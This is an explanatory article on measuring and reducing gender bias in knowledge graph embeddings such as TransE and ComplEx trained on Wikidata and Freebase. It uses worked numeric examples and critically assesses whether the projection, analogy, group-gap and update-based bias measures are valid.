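# Measuring Social Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Demographic Seed Terms, and Whether the Measures Are Valid

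## Knowledge graphs, embeddings and tests built on seed terms

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist). Search engines, recommender systems and question-answering programs use these graphs. Volunteers edit Wikidata, one of the largest open knowledge graphs, which holds facts about far more men than women. A knowledge graph embedding turns the entities and relations into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a program can calculate how plausible a missing fact is.

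Since 2019, researchers have tested these vectors for social bias. They pick a few entities, called seed terms, to represent demographic groups, most often "male" and "female", and measure how strongly the vectors associate each one with an attribute, most often occupation. The result is a score for an occupation such as "banker" or "nurse". The score is hard to interpret because it may reflect social bias or something related, such as which people are in the database. Social scientists call this a question of construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the abstract concept it is named after.

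### Triples and missing facts

A toy graph of seven facts is enough to show the parts:

- (Marie Curie, gender, female)
- (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist)
- (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, gender, male)
- (Pierre Curie, occupation, physicist)
- (Florence Nightingale, gender, female)
- (Florence Nightingale, occupation, nurse)

"Female" and "nurse" are entities here, just like Marie Curie, and each has its own vector. Researchers can use "female" as a seed term only because it has a vector. In Wikidata, every entity and relation also has an identifier (Albert Einstein is Q937, country of citizenship is P27). In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das and Soni (2025) filtered a full copy of Wikidata and were left with 1.32 billion triples about 93 million entities.

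The toy graph lacks the fact that Marie Curie was also a physicist, and real graphs have many such gaps. Link prediction is the task of filling them. A program takes an incomplete triple such as (Marie Curie, occupation, ?), scores every candidate tail and ranks the candidates. This works because the facts in a graph are partly redundant. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, give the example of birthplaces, where the city of birth determines the country of birth. Many inferences are less certain. Someone born in Athens, for example, is only probably Greek. Similarly, if most of the nurses in a graph are women, a person's gender becomes evidence about her occupation, much as birthplace is evidence about nationality.

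### How training works

The program that trains an embedding starts from random vectors and adjusts them over many rounds. A graph lists no false facts to contrast with the true ones, so the program makes some by replacing the head or tail of a real triple with a random entity. For example, (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist) becomes (Marie Curie, occupation, nurse). A formula called the score function rates how plausible each triple is, and the program adjusts the vectors until the real triples outscore the corrupted ones.

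*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) proposed TransE, which has the simplest score function in wide use. TransE represents each relation as a vector that, when added to the head entity's vector, should give a point near the tail entity's vector.

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The double bars stand for length, so the score is minus the distance between the landing point and the tail, and the best possible score is zero.

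In a two-dimensional example, Marie Curie has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the relation "occupation" has (0.3, −0.5), chemist has (0.96, 0.28) and nurse has (0.28, −0.96). Each entity vector has length 1. Bordes and colleagues require this because the program could otherwise lower its penalty just by making the vectors longer. Marie Curie plus occupation is (0.9, 0.3). Subtracting chemist from this sum gives (−0.06, 0.02), a distance of about 0.06, and subtracting nurse gives (0.62, 1.26), a distance of about 1.40. A triple's score is its distance with a minus sign, so a link predictor ranks chemist, at −0.06, well ahead of nurse, at −1.40.

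For each pair of a real and a corrupted triple, Bordes and colleagues compute a penalty equal to a fixed margin plus the distance for the real triple minus the distance for the corrupted one, or zero if the result is negative. With a margin of 1, the pair above gives 1 + 0.06 − 1.40, which is negative, so the penalty is zero and the vectors don't change. If physicist is at (1, 0) and happens to be chosen as the random replacement, the distance for the corrupted triple is only about 0.32 and the penalty is about 0.74. The program then pushes physicist away from Marie Curie, even though she was a physicist. Training can treat a true fact as false because nobody has entered it in the graph, so missing facts also affect the vectors.

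The same arithmetic explains how gender gets into the vectors of occupations when no triple connects the two directly. Suppose training fitted the toy graph perfectly. Florence Nightingale plus gender would equal female, so her vector would be female − gender, and nurse would lie at female − gender + occupation. By the same steps physicist, through Pierre Curie, would lie at male − gender + occupation. Subtract one from the other and everything cancels except the seed terms:

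physicist − nurse = male − female

No real embedding fits this well. A perfect fit would put all women at a single point, but the other facts about them (birthplaces, employers, spouses) separate their vectors, and most occupations have holders of both genders. Some of the tendency still remains, and seed-term tests are attempts to detect it.

TransE has a weakness that particularly affects occupations, since one person can have several. Adding the vector for occupation to the vector for Marie Curie gives a single point, which cannot coincide with both chemist and physicist unless those two share a vector. *Graph-Embedding Empowered Entity Retrieval* (2025), a study of search for people, places and things, says newer models were developed partly because TransE does not properly embed relations in which one head has many tails, or many heads have many tails.

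Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplied where TransE adds. Their model, DistMult, takes the product of the three vectors in each dimension k and sums the products:

score(h, r, t) = Σₖ hₖ rₖ tₖ

The relation vector weights each dimension. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist) gets the same score as (chemist, occupation, Marie Curie). This does little harm when all the candidates for the tail are occupations, but it is a defect for "parent of", where swapping the head and tail changes who is the parent.

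ComplEx, the model of Trouillon and colleagues, repairs the defect with complex numbers:

score(h, r, t) = Re(Σₖ hₖ rₖ t̄ₖ)

The bar flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the sum. In one dimension, with h = 1, r = i and t = i, the score is 1 · i · (−i) = 1, but swapping head and tail gives i · i · 1 = −1. On an artificial graph of 30 entities, with one relation that always holds both ways and one that never does, DistMult could predict only the two-way relation correctly. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also uses complex numbers, representing each relation as a rotation that should carry the head onto the tail.

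The formulas differ mathematically, but it is unclear how much the choice between them matters. Yang and colleagues tested link prediction on a dataset of 14,951 entities from Freebase, an older general-purpose graph. DistMult ranked the right entity in the top ten 57.7% of the time, and TransE 53.9%. Bordes and colleagues had earlier reported 47.1% for TransE on the same data. Yang and colleagues attributed this 6.8-point difference mainly to the training algorithm, and it is larger than the 3.8-point gap between the two models. Two bias studies of nominally the same model may therefore disagree because they trained it differently.

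Bias studies sometimes depart from the textbook formulas. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) were the first to test graph embeddings for social bias. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, they replaced TransE's distance with a dot product (multiply the coordinates pairwise and add). With the numbers above, chemist then scores 0.95 and nurse −0.04. The order is the same but the scale is different, so bias scores built from differences between such numbers have no fixed unit for comparing models.

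All four models have vectors only for entities that were in the graph during training, as *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) points out in its review of the method. A group with no entity in the graph therefore cannot serve as a seed term.

### Where these embeddings are still in use

These models are old by machine learning standards, but people still use them, often in biomedicine. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compares TransE, its variant TransR, RotatE, ComplEx and DistMult at drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a graph embedding supplies its 100 best-scoring drugs for a disease and a language model proposes others based on the disease's mechanism. Some newer systems also reuse the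 old score functions. In *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), a neural network computes vectors even for entities that were absent in training, and plain TransE then scores the triples. Engineers also use the scores to find errors, since a triple already in the graph may be wrong if its score is very low, as *ADKGD* (2025) explains.

Language models now do much of the link prediction where entities have names and descriptions in ordinary language. Some newer models generate the missing entity directly, according to the overview *LLMs+Graphs* (2026). *Learning Chain Of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and even Literals* (2026) describes two other approaches: fine-tuning a language model on triples written as text, and prompting an unmodified model with link prediction posed as a multiple-choice question.

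Adding a pre-trained language model can make predictions much more accurate. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, trained TransE, DistMult, RotatE and SimKGC, which includes such a language model, on three million Wikidata facts about people. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When predicting missing tails, SimKGC scored 0.65, and TransE, the best of the other three, scored 0.38. The advantage is probably smaller for obscure facts. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that language models complete facts about well-attested entities reliably but struggle with rare combinations.

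The shift limits bias testing because a test that requires a vector for "female" and a score function does not work on a system that only writes out an answer. Schwertmann and colleagues measured predictions instead of vectors for roughly this reason.

### Seed terms in word embeddings

Seed-term tests began with word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that appear around it in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a 300-dimensional embedding of Google News articles. Differences between vectors often correspond to relations between words, so man − woman is close to king − queen. In the Google News embedding, man − woman is also close to computer programmer − homemaker.

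Bolukbasi and colleagues used the seed words "she" and "he" to define a direction, the difference between their vectors, and located every occupation along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he" end. A single pair of words can be unreliable ("man" can also mean mankind, or serve as a verb), so they took ten pairs, including woman–man and Mary–John, and extracted the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. They then calculated the cosine between this direction and each of 327 occupation words. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average, ignoring sign, was 0.08.

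The geometry alone does not show that these positions are related to stereotypes, so Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and the rank correlation between their judgments and the positions on the she–he line was 0.51. The researchers also generated 150 she–he analogies from the embedding. At least five of ten workers rated 29 of them as stereotypes (nurse–surgeon, for example) and 72 as appropriate (queen–king). The correlation is moderate, so the direction reflects stereotypes but also a good deal else.

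For each of their ten seed pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how often words that crowd workers had named as stereotypically gendered lay nearer to the matching seed. Daughter–son was right 91% of the time and she–he 89%. Female–male was right only 75% of the time, the lowest of the ten, and the graph studies use "female" and "male" as their seeds. It is hard to say whether this weakness carries over to graphs. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that phrases like "male nurse" distort the word "male" in text, but a graph contains no phrases, and "male" is a single entity linked to people by a gender relation.

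The other ancestor is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer a person's associations from reaction times, and used cosines in place of reaction times. Let A be a set of male words and B a set of female words. The association of any other word w is

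s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with A) − (mean cosine of w with B)

If "salary" has a mean cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.22 with the female ones, its association, s, is 0.08 towards male. The test averages s over one list, such as career words, and subtracts the average over another, such as family words. A result near zero means the two lists do not differ. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) summarises the best-known finding, that career words lay closer to male names and words, and family words closer to female ones. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that the test also has a null hypothesis of no difference, so a researcher can estimate how surprising a result is. Writers describing this test often call "he" and "she" the attribute words, but in work on graphs the attribute is the occupation or other trait, and the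 words for groups are the seeds.

Such tests can't be moved to a graph just by swapping words for entities, because a graph embedding model connects a person to an occupation only through a relation. If painter is at (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier two-dimensional example, Marie Curie's vector is closer to painter (a distance of 0.28) than to chemist (0.63). Once the program adds the relation, chemist is closer (0.06 against 0.32). Fisher and colleagues therefore argue that plain distance is the wrong measure for graph embeddings, and the mismatch gets worse as the score function gets more elaborate. Some later researchers adapted the methods of Bolukbasi and colleagues to TransE, while others built their measures on the score function itself.

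### Social bias and two kinds of harm

A nonzero score can reflect what a word means rather than a social bias. "Brother", for example, should lie closer to "man" than to "woman". Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, call a model socially biased when it represents members of some social groups in a way that differs systematically and unfairly from how it represents others. A formula can establish that a difference is systematic, but someone has to judge case by case whether it is unfair.

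Researchers distinguish two harms. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities and resources. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a web search for computer science doctoral students in which two students' pages differ only in the names Mary and John. If the embedding places "John" nearer to computing terms, his page ranks higher and an employer sees it first. Representational harm covers insult, distorted portrayal and absence. Schwertmann and colleagues also include unequal performance, for instance a link predictor that gets women's occupations wrong more often than men's. The two harms can overlap, since they concede that such a model might be used for job applications or credit approval. Both harms can also arise in error detection. If a woman's vector lowers the score for "politician", a program that checks new facts is more likely to reject a true statement that she is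 one, a risk that Fisher and colleagues raise.

Kraft and Usbeck argue that a graph can record the world accurately and still lead to false predictions. Their example is a graph of United States presidents, which is accurate if all of them are men, but the prediction that a woman cannot become president is false because no law prevents it. This argument seems right for predictions about what people can do. It is weaker for filling in a missing fact about a particular historical person, where gender is informative and a predictor without it would probably make more mistakes. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, let whoever uses the embedding decide what to keep, and note that gender may be worth keeping in medical data because it helps with diagnosis.

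### Three gaps between groups

Instead of examining vectors, a researcher can look at a model's answers and compare groups. For this purpose the occupation that a link predictor ranks first counts as its answer. Suppose a model has labelled ten men and ten women, and the occupation of interest is engineer:

| Group | People | True engineers | Labelled "engineer" | Correct "engineer" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
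| Men | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Women | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The demographic parity gap compares how often the model gives each group the label, whether or not the label is correct. The model labels 5 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women as engineers, so the gap is 50% − 20% = 30 percentage points.

Precision is the share of the model's "engineer" labels that are correct. It is 80% for men (4 of 5) and 100% for women (2 of 2), a gap of 20 percentage points in the women's favour.

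Recall is the share of true holders that the model finds. It finds 4 of the 5 male engineers (80%) and 2 of the 4 female engineers (50%), so the recall gap is 30 points, to the women's disadvantage. Schwertmann and colleagues define each gap as an absolute value, so a reader who sees only "20" and "30" would not know that the precision gap favors women and the recall gap favors men. In small groups, a single person can also change the result substantially. If one of the two women labeled as engineers had been a teacher, precision for women would have dropped from 100% to 50%.

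The measures also differ in what they treat as ideal. A flawless model would label five men and four women in this table. Its precision and recall gaps would be zero, yet it would still show a demographic parity gap of 10 points, because the men in the data really are engineers more often. The three quantities hang together by a simple identity:

share labelled = share of true holders × recall ÷ precision

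For men that is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and for women 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.2. If two groups have the same precision and the same recall (above zero) but different shares of true holders, they must receive the label at different rates. So a model that correctly identifies any engineers can close all three gaps at once only if the same share of men and women in the data are engineers.

Studies use different names for these gaps. They often call the precision gap "predictive parity" and the recall gap "equality of opportunity" or a difference in true positive rates. Keidar and colleagues' formula for predictive parity is calculated among people who truly hold the occupation, so it is actually a recall gap.

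## Analogies and a gender direction in Wikidata embeddings

Bourli and Pitoura (2020), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' two tests for word embeddings (analogies and the gender direction) to TransE embeddings of Wikidata. Bourli's 2021 master's thesis of the same title describes both tests in more detail.

Training on all of Wikidata took too much time and memory, so Bourli kept the occupations that more than 500 people hold, the people who hold them, and every other triple about those people. This left 16.4 million triples, and 83% of the people are men. Bourli trained 100-dimensional vectors with TransE and its variant TransH. TransH first projects the head and tail onto a plane specific to the relation, so a person can have one position for "occupation" and another for "spouse". For religion, nationality and ethnicity, Bourli used FB13, a small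 part of Freebase.

### Woman is to x as man is to y

An analogy has two seed terms, a and b, and two occupations, x and y. It fits well if the step from b to a points the same way as the step from y to x:

score(x, y) = cos(a − b, x − y)

To compare only related occupations, Bourli sets the score to zero when x and y are more than 2 apart. This cutoff probably excludes nothing, because two vectors of length 1 cannot be more than 2 apart. Even dentist and carpenter, Bourli's example of an unrelated pair, are only 1.4 apart.

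Kraft and Usbeck give a different formula in their survey, cos(a + r − b, x + r − y), where r is the vector for "has occupation". This would be a poor test because adding r to both differences can make them look similar when they are not. If a − b is (1, 0) and x − y is (0, 1), their cosine is 0, but adding r = (1, 1) to both raises it to 0.8. Bourli's formula has no r, so the survey's version is probably a mistake, although the method may have changed between the 2020 paper and the thesis.

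According to Kraft and Usbeck, the top analogy in the 2020 paper was "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson". Another highly ranked pair, Japanese entertainer and businessperson, reflects no evident stereotype. In the thesis, the best TransE pairs are model–film director and model–engineer, both scoring 0.91. These scores are too high to be noise, since even the best pair from Bourli's 500 occupations would probably score below 0.5 if the vectors were random.

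The lists are less informative than they look, though. "Model" is the female half of nine of the ten pairs that Bourli prints for TransE and TransH, so these pairs mostly describe one occupation. For Judaism and Catholicism, the best pair is rabbi–pope (0.71), which is true by definition. Someone has to separate such pairs from stereotypes, and Kraft and Usbeck object that nobody systematically rated these results, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had asked crowd workers to rate theirs.

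### The projection score

Instead of combining ten seed pairs, Bourli uses a single difference, female − male, on the grounds that a graph links all the men to one entity and all the women to the other. If d is this difference scaled to length 1 and o is an occupation's vector, then

projection score(o) = |o · d|

Kraft and Usbeck describe a version that averages this absolute value over a set of occupations. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the bias. The average is 0.3 if nurse is at 0.3 and engineer at −0.3, but also if both are at −0.3 and so lean male. Bourli recovers the direction separately, by checking whether an occupation has the larger cosine with "male" or with "female".

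The score also depends on vector length, so doubling a vector doubles its score without changing its direction. The highest score for a female occupation is 0.53 with TransE (softball player) and 0.19 with TransH (actor). The lower score is not evidence that TransH is less biased, because TransH projects vectors onto a plane, which shortens them.

The averages are also close to what chance would produce. A random vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions has an average projection score of about 0.08. With TransE, Bourli's female occupations average 0.14, the male ones 0.07 and the neutral ones 0.06. So the score is higher for the female occupations but hardly distinguishes the male ones from the neutral ones.

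The projection also has a problem specific to graphs, because it ignores the relation vectors, which help determine where occupations lie. In the perfectly fitted toy graph, nurse was at female − gender + occupation and physicist at male − gender + occupation. Suppose female and male have projections of 0.5 and −0.5, and occupation − gender adds 0.2. Then nurse is at 0.7, physicist is at −0.3, and an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would be near 0.2. Nurse would therefore score as more than twice as biased as physicist, and the balanced occupation as somewhat biased. The size of this shift in Wikidata depends on the trained vectors.

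The two tests also pick out different occupations as the most gendered. With TransE, the five occupations with the highest projections on the female side are softball player, netballer, glamour model, Playboy Playmate and fashion model. The top five on the male side are bishop, antiquarian, archbishop, flying ace and colonial administrator. None of the ten appears in the top five analogies. The analogy score is a cosine, so it divides the gender difference between two occupations by their total distance. A pair that differs in little besides gender can therefore outrank a pair with a much larger gender difference.

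### Comparing the vectors with the graph

A model may reproduce the frequencies in its data, so Bourli also measured those frequencies. The data score is the share of all men who hold an occupation minus the share of all women who hold it. Association football player has the most male score, at 9.2 percentage points, and actor has the most female, at −15.6.

For TransH, the data scores correlate strongly with the projection scores (0.86 among male occupations and 0.87 among female ones). For TransE, the correlations are near zero (−0.14 and −0.07). Bourli attributes this to TransE's difficulty with relations that have many heads and tails. The data score may also contribute, because it is always small for rare occupations. If 600 women and no men in this graph were netballers, the difference would be only 0.18 points, yet the vector for netballer could reasonably point far towards "female".

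To test for amplification, Bourli used the model to rank people by how likely they were to hold a given occupation, then compared the gender balance at the top of the ranking with the balance among actual holders. For the five most female occupations under TransE, women's share of the top ten was 16 percentage points higher than expected, a difference of about 8 places out of 50. In the top 100, their share was only 0.4 points higher. For the five most male occupations, men's share was between 2 and 4.4 points higher than expected. Under TransH, men's share of the top ten was 6 points lower than expected.

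Bourli concludes that embeddings often amplify the bias in the data. The evidence supports this for the top few places in some rankings, where one would expect amplification from any model that treats gender as evidence. But the evidence is too limited and depends too much on the cutoff to support a general claim about how much embeddings amplify bias.

### Subtracting the gender direction

Attempts to remove bias are a useful check on the measures, because a good measure should fall when the bias falls and stay up when it doesn't. Bourli's method subtracts part of an occupation's projection from its vector:

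new o = o − λ (o · d) d

Setting λ = 1 ("hard" debiasing) removes the whole projection of o onto d, and setting λ = 0.5 ("soft" debiasing) removes half of it. For example, if o is (0.8, 0.6) and d is (1, 0), hard debiasing gives (0, 0.6) and soft debiasing gives (0.4, 0.6).

The new projection is always (1 − λ) times the old one, for any vectors and any direction d, including one unrelated to gender. Bourli reports that the average projection for female occupations under TransE fell from 0.14 to 0.07 and then to 0, and concludes that hard debiasing removes the bias information completely. The fall confirms that the subtraction was done correctly, but it is not evidence about bias.

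A projection of 0 may not be neutral. In the example with the shift of 0.2, a woman's vector plus "occupation" has a projection of 0.7, and a man's has −0.3. Hard debiasing moves every occupation to 0, which is closer to the man's projection than to the woman's, so a link predictor would favour men for every occupation.

Other tests are more informative because the subtraction does not determine their results in advance. Bourli found that debiasing raised the minority group's numbers in many top-ten rankings and reduced accuracy only slightly. For the 40 most gendered occupations, the share of correct answers in the TransE top ten fell from 76% to 71% under hard debiasing. Bourli also clustered the FB13 occupations before and after debiasing with λ = 0.8. The clusters became more even in religion, nationality and ethnicity, but many remained lopsided. Since λ = 0.8 leaves a fifth of the projection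 in place, some of the remaining imbalance may be due to incomplete subtraction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already made the general objection for word embeddings. Subtracting one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original projection, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to group the hard-debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

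Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is an indicator of bias and that removing it mostly hides the bias. The first claim seems right, but the second is harder to establish, because gender information that can be recovered from the vectors is not always a stereotype. The most female words in their experiments include "breastfeeding", which any useful embedding will place near other words about mothers. Still, their experiments show that vectors with zero projection onto the gender direction are not necessarily gender-neutral.

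Better linear methods still leave gender information in word vectors. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), after the vectors were treated with LEACE, a linear method, a classifier could still recover gender 96.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced this to about 53% but damaged the vectors more. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to below 0.60.

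### Training against a gender predictor

Researchers have also tried adversarial training on graph embeddings, in which a classifier is trained to predict gender from a person's vector while the vector is changed to prevent this. Bourli changed only occupation vectors, so people's vectors kept all their gender information.

Leaving the gender triples out of the training data does not achieve the same result. In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) tried this on FB15K, a subset of Freebase. A neural network still predicted gender with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for always guessing the more common gender, because the remaining triples, such as those about occupations, contain clues to a person's gender.

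The paper's own method keeps the gender triples but adds a weighted penalty whenever the score function gives "male" and "female" different scores for a person. When gender is plainly relevant, such as in predicting that someone is a nun, the method adds gender back through a separate vector.

Fisher and colleagues then checked the result in two ways. First, they measured the difference between the score for a person's recorded gender and the score for the other gender, which is the gap the penalty acts on. Second, they tested whether a separately trained neural network could predict gender from the vector.

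| Graph | Score gap, before and after | Gender predicted correctly, before and after | Always guessing the more common gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K (weight 1) | 2.79 → 0.19 | 99.0% → 76.7% | 76.7% |
| FB3M (weight 1) | 2.25 → 0.44 | 99.0% → 97.9% | 77.8% |
| FB3M (weight 100) | 2.25 → 0.01 | 99.0% → 78.8% | 77.8% |
| Wikidata (weight 1) | 2.06 → 0.49 | 99.8% → 97.9% | 77.7% |

On Wikidata the score gap fell by about three quarters, but the network could still predict gender almost perfectly. Judged by the score gap alone, the method would have seemed mostly successful. A much higher weight fixed the same problem on FB3M, a larger subset of Freebase, but Fisher and colleagues did not retrain on Wikidata because of the computation required. They also warn that the checking network should be at least as powerful as any model that will later use the vectors. The good results on FB15K and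 FB3M therefore show only that a network with one hidden layer found almost nothing.

Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, pass a trained model's vectors through a filter without changing the model itself. The filter learns to change each vector as little as possible while preventing a second network from predicting gender. They tested it on about 200,000 triples about Americans from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, using TransH and a related model, TransD. Newly trained classifiers predicted gender with 67–68% accuracy before filtering and 44–54% after it.

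Arduini and colleagues say this reduces gender prediction to chance without harming occupation prediction. That is fair for TransH, where accuracy on occupations stayed at 48–49%, but for TransD it fell from 49% to 41–44%. Their gender classifiers also began at only 67% accuracy, which is odd because Fisher and colleagues could predict gender from unfiltered vectors with 99% accuracy. The two studies used different graphs and models, which may explain the gap, but a weak classifier would also make a filter look more effective than it is.

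Both studies train a new predictor after debiasing, so their results are at least more informative than a drop in a projection that debiasing reduces by construction. Kraft and Usbeck conclude more generally that the effect of debiasing is hard to judge while the measures of bias are so limited.

### Debiasing results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer work measures bias in predictions instead of vectors. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) compared seven debiasing methods on data from Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO, another general-purpose graph. The models were graph neural networks, which classify a person from their own attributes and those of the people linked to them. Improving fairness reduced accuracy more on these graphs than on the social networks and synthetic data that earlier studies had used.

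For Wikidata, part of the reason is that the task was to predict who is a politician, and 77% of the labelled men are politicians but only 21% of the labelled women. Even a perfectly accurate model would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 56 points, and closing that gap reduces accuracy. *Fair-RGNN* (2025), however, reports less gender–occupation bias with no loss of predictive performance for graph neural networks on three knowledge graph datasets.

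Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested whether someone who never sees the vectors can still recover gender. A RotatE model recommended films to users, and a second, smaller model predicted each user's gender from the recommendations alone. With five recommendations per user from the Yahoo Movies dataset, the smaller model was 70% accurate, compared with 52% for lists of random films. Replacing three of the five films with random ones lowered its accuracy only to 65%, but reduced the recommendations' value, as scored by the RotatE model, by 39%. These results are preliminary and cover one type of embedding, but they suggest that a model's ordinary outputs can reveal gender without being queried for it directly.

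## Shifting a person's vector towards "male" or "female"

Bourli's projection uses only an occupation's vector and the two seed terms. Fisher and colleagues had already built a bias test in 2019 that uses the score function. They move a person's vector a small step towards "male" and away from "female", then check which occupations become more or less plausible for that person.

The formulas suggest that this update-based score is closely related to the projection, although Kraft and Usbeck list the two as separate kinds of measurement and Bourli also presents them as different. For both models that Fisher and colleagues trained, the person's vector drops out of the calculation, and with TransE the score reduces to a projection onto the gender direction.

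Fisher and colleagues trained TransE on Wikidata, and both TransE and ComplEx on FB3M, the Freebase subset. They didn't train ComplEx on all of Wikidata because it would have taken too much computation. Each vector has 200 dimensions. For every real triple, they generated 1,000 corrupted ones, used a softmax to turn the 1,001 scores into probabilities, and trained the model to raise the probability of the real triple.

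### Distances and pairs of people

Fisher and colleagues accept that distances are good enough to expose bias in word embeddings, where other researchers have found that the bias carries over into tasks such as machine translation. They object to using distances on graphs because the model applies a relation before it compares a person with an occupation. This is a good argument against measuring the distance from a person to an occupation, but it is less clear that the argument applies to the projection, which doesn't involve a person.

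The obvious alternative is to use the score function on two real people. Fisher and colleagues tried this with Barack and Michelle Obama, taking his score for each occupation minus hers:

gap(occupation) = score(Barack, has profession, occupation) − score(Michelle, has profession, occupation)

The results make little sense as a measure of gender. The most "male" occupation in Wikidata is zoologist (a gap of 8.10), ahead of President of the United States (7.71), and the top twenty also include supervillain and ballet dancer. The most "female" occupation is lawyer (a gap of 8.66 in the female direction), although the graph has 55,205 male lawyers and 5,691 female ones. Military commander also comes out as female (6.02), although the graph has 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones.

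The results are different when the couple is Donald and Melania Trump. Only zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist are among the twenty most male occupations for both couples, and only editor is among the twenty most female for both. With the Trumps, auxiliary bishop comes out as a female occupation. Fisher and colleagues conclude that such comparisons depend more on the chosen people than on gender.

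The formula shows why. Their TransE score is a dot product, (person + relation) · occupation, so the relation cancels when one person's score is subtracted from the other's:

gap(occupation) = (Barack − Michelle) · occupation

This is already a kind of projection onto the line between two individuals. The Obamas' vectors differ in gender and in everything else the graph records about them, and the dot product sums all these differences.

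Averaging over many couples would remove most of the noise, but Fisher and colleagues reject this because they want to know whether gender alone raises a score, and men and women in the graph also hold different jobs. All the military commanders are men, so the average man would score higher for military commander simply because the model gives the real commanders high scores. Separating the effect of gender from the effect of jobs is reasonable, but it may be hard in practice. In the perfectly fitted toy graph, Pierre Curie minus Marie Curie is exactly male − female, so comparing a man with a woman would give the same answer as comparing the seed terms. Real embeddings fit less well, but "male" still gets its position from the men connected to it, including the military commanders.

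### The update, step by step

The calculation begins with how strongly the model prefers "male" to "female" for a given person:

m = score(person, gender, male) − score(person, gender, female)

Next comes the gradient of m, which is the direction in which a small movement of the person's vector raises m fastest. The person moves along it by a step size α, which Fisher and colleagues set to 0.01:

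new person = person + α × gradient of m

Only the person's vector changes. The effect is the same as one extra round of training on two triples, with (person, gender, male) as the true triple and (person, gender, female) as the false one. The paper describes the person as becoming "more male" according to the model's encoding of masculinity.

The program then scores the occupation again and takes the difference:

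change = score(new person, has profession, banker) − score(person, has profession, banker)

If the change is positive, shifting this person's vector towards "male" has made "banker" more plausible. Fisher and colleagues repeat the calculation for every human in the graph and average the changes to get the score for "banker". They swap the seed terms to find the most female occupations.

The method is practical because it uses embeddings already trained in the ordinary way, needs no separate prediction task, and works with any score function that has a gradient. Later authors call the result "translational likelihood", which is slightly misleading because the formula uses raw scores, not probabilities.

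### Gendered occupations in Wikidata and Freebase

The Wikidata results for TransE look far more sensible than the Obama comparison. Fisher and colleagues print the top twenty occupations in each direction, limited to those with at least 20 people. These eight are among them:

| Occupation | Direction | Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military commander | male | 0.128 | 1,077 | 0 |
| Banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
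| Engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
| Homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Activist | female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| Nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

Military commander is now on the male side. The twenty most male occupations all have more men than women, and the twenty most female all have more women than men. So the direction is consistent with the data at least at the extremes, the only part of the ranking that Fisher and colleagues report.

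The order within each list is harder to explain because it doesn't always follow the gender proportions. Banker scores higher than priest, although men are 96% of the bankers and 99% of the priests. Activist scores slightly higher than nurse, although women are only 61% of the activists and 90% of the nurses. Fisher and colleagues report a strong correlation between the scores and the counts but don't give a coefficient. They say the many connections in a graph make the exceptions difficult to diagnose.

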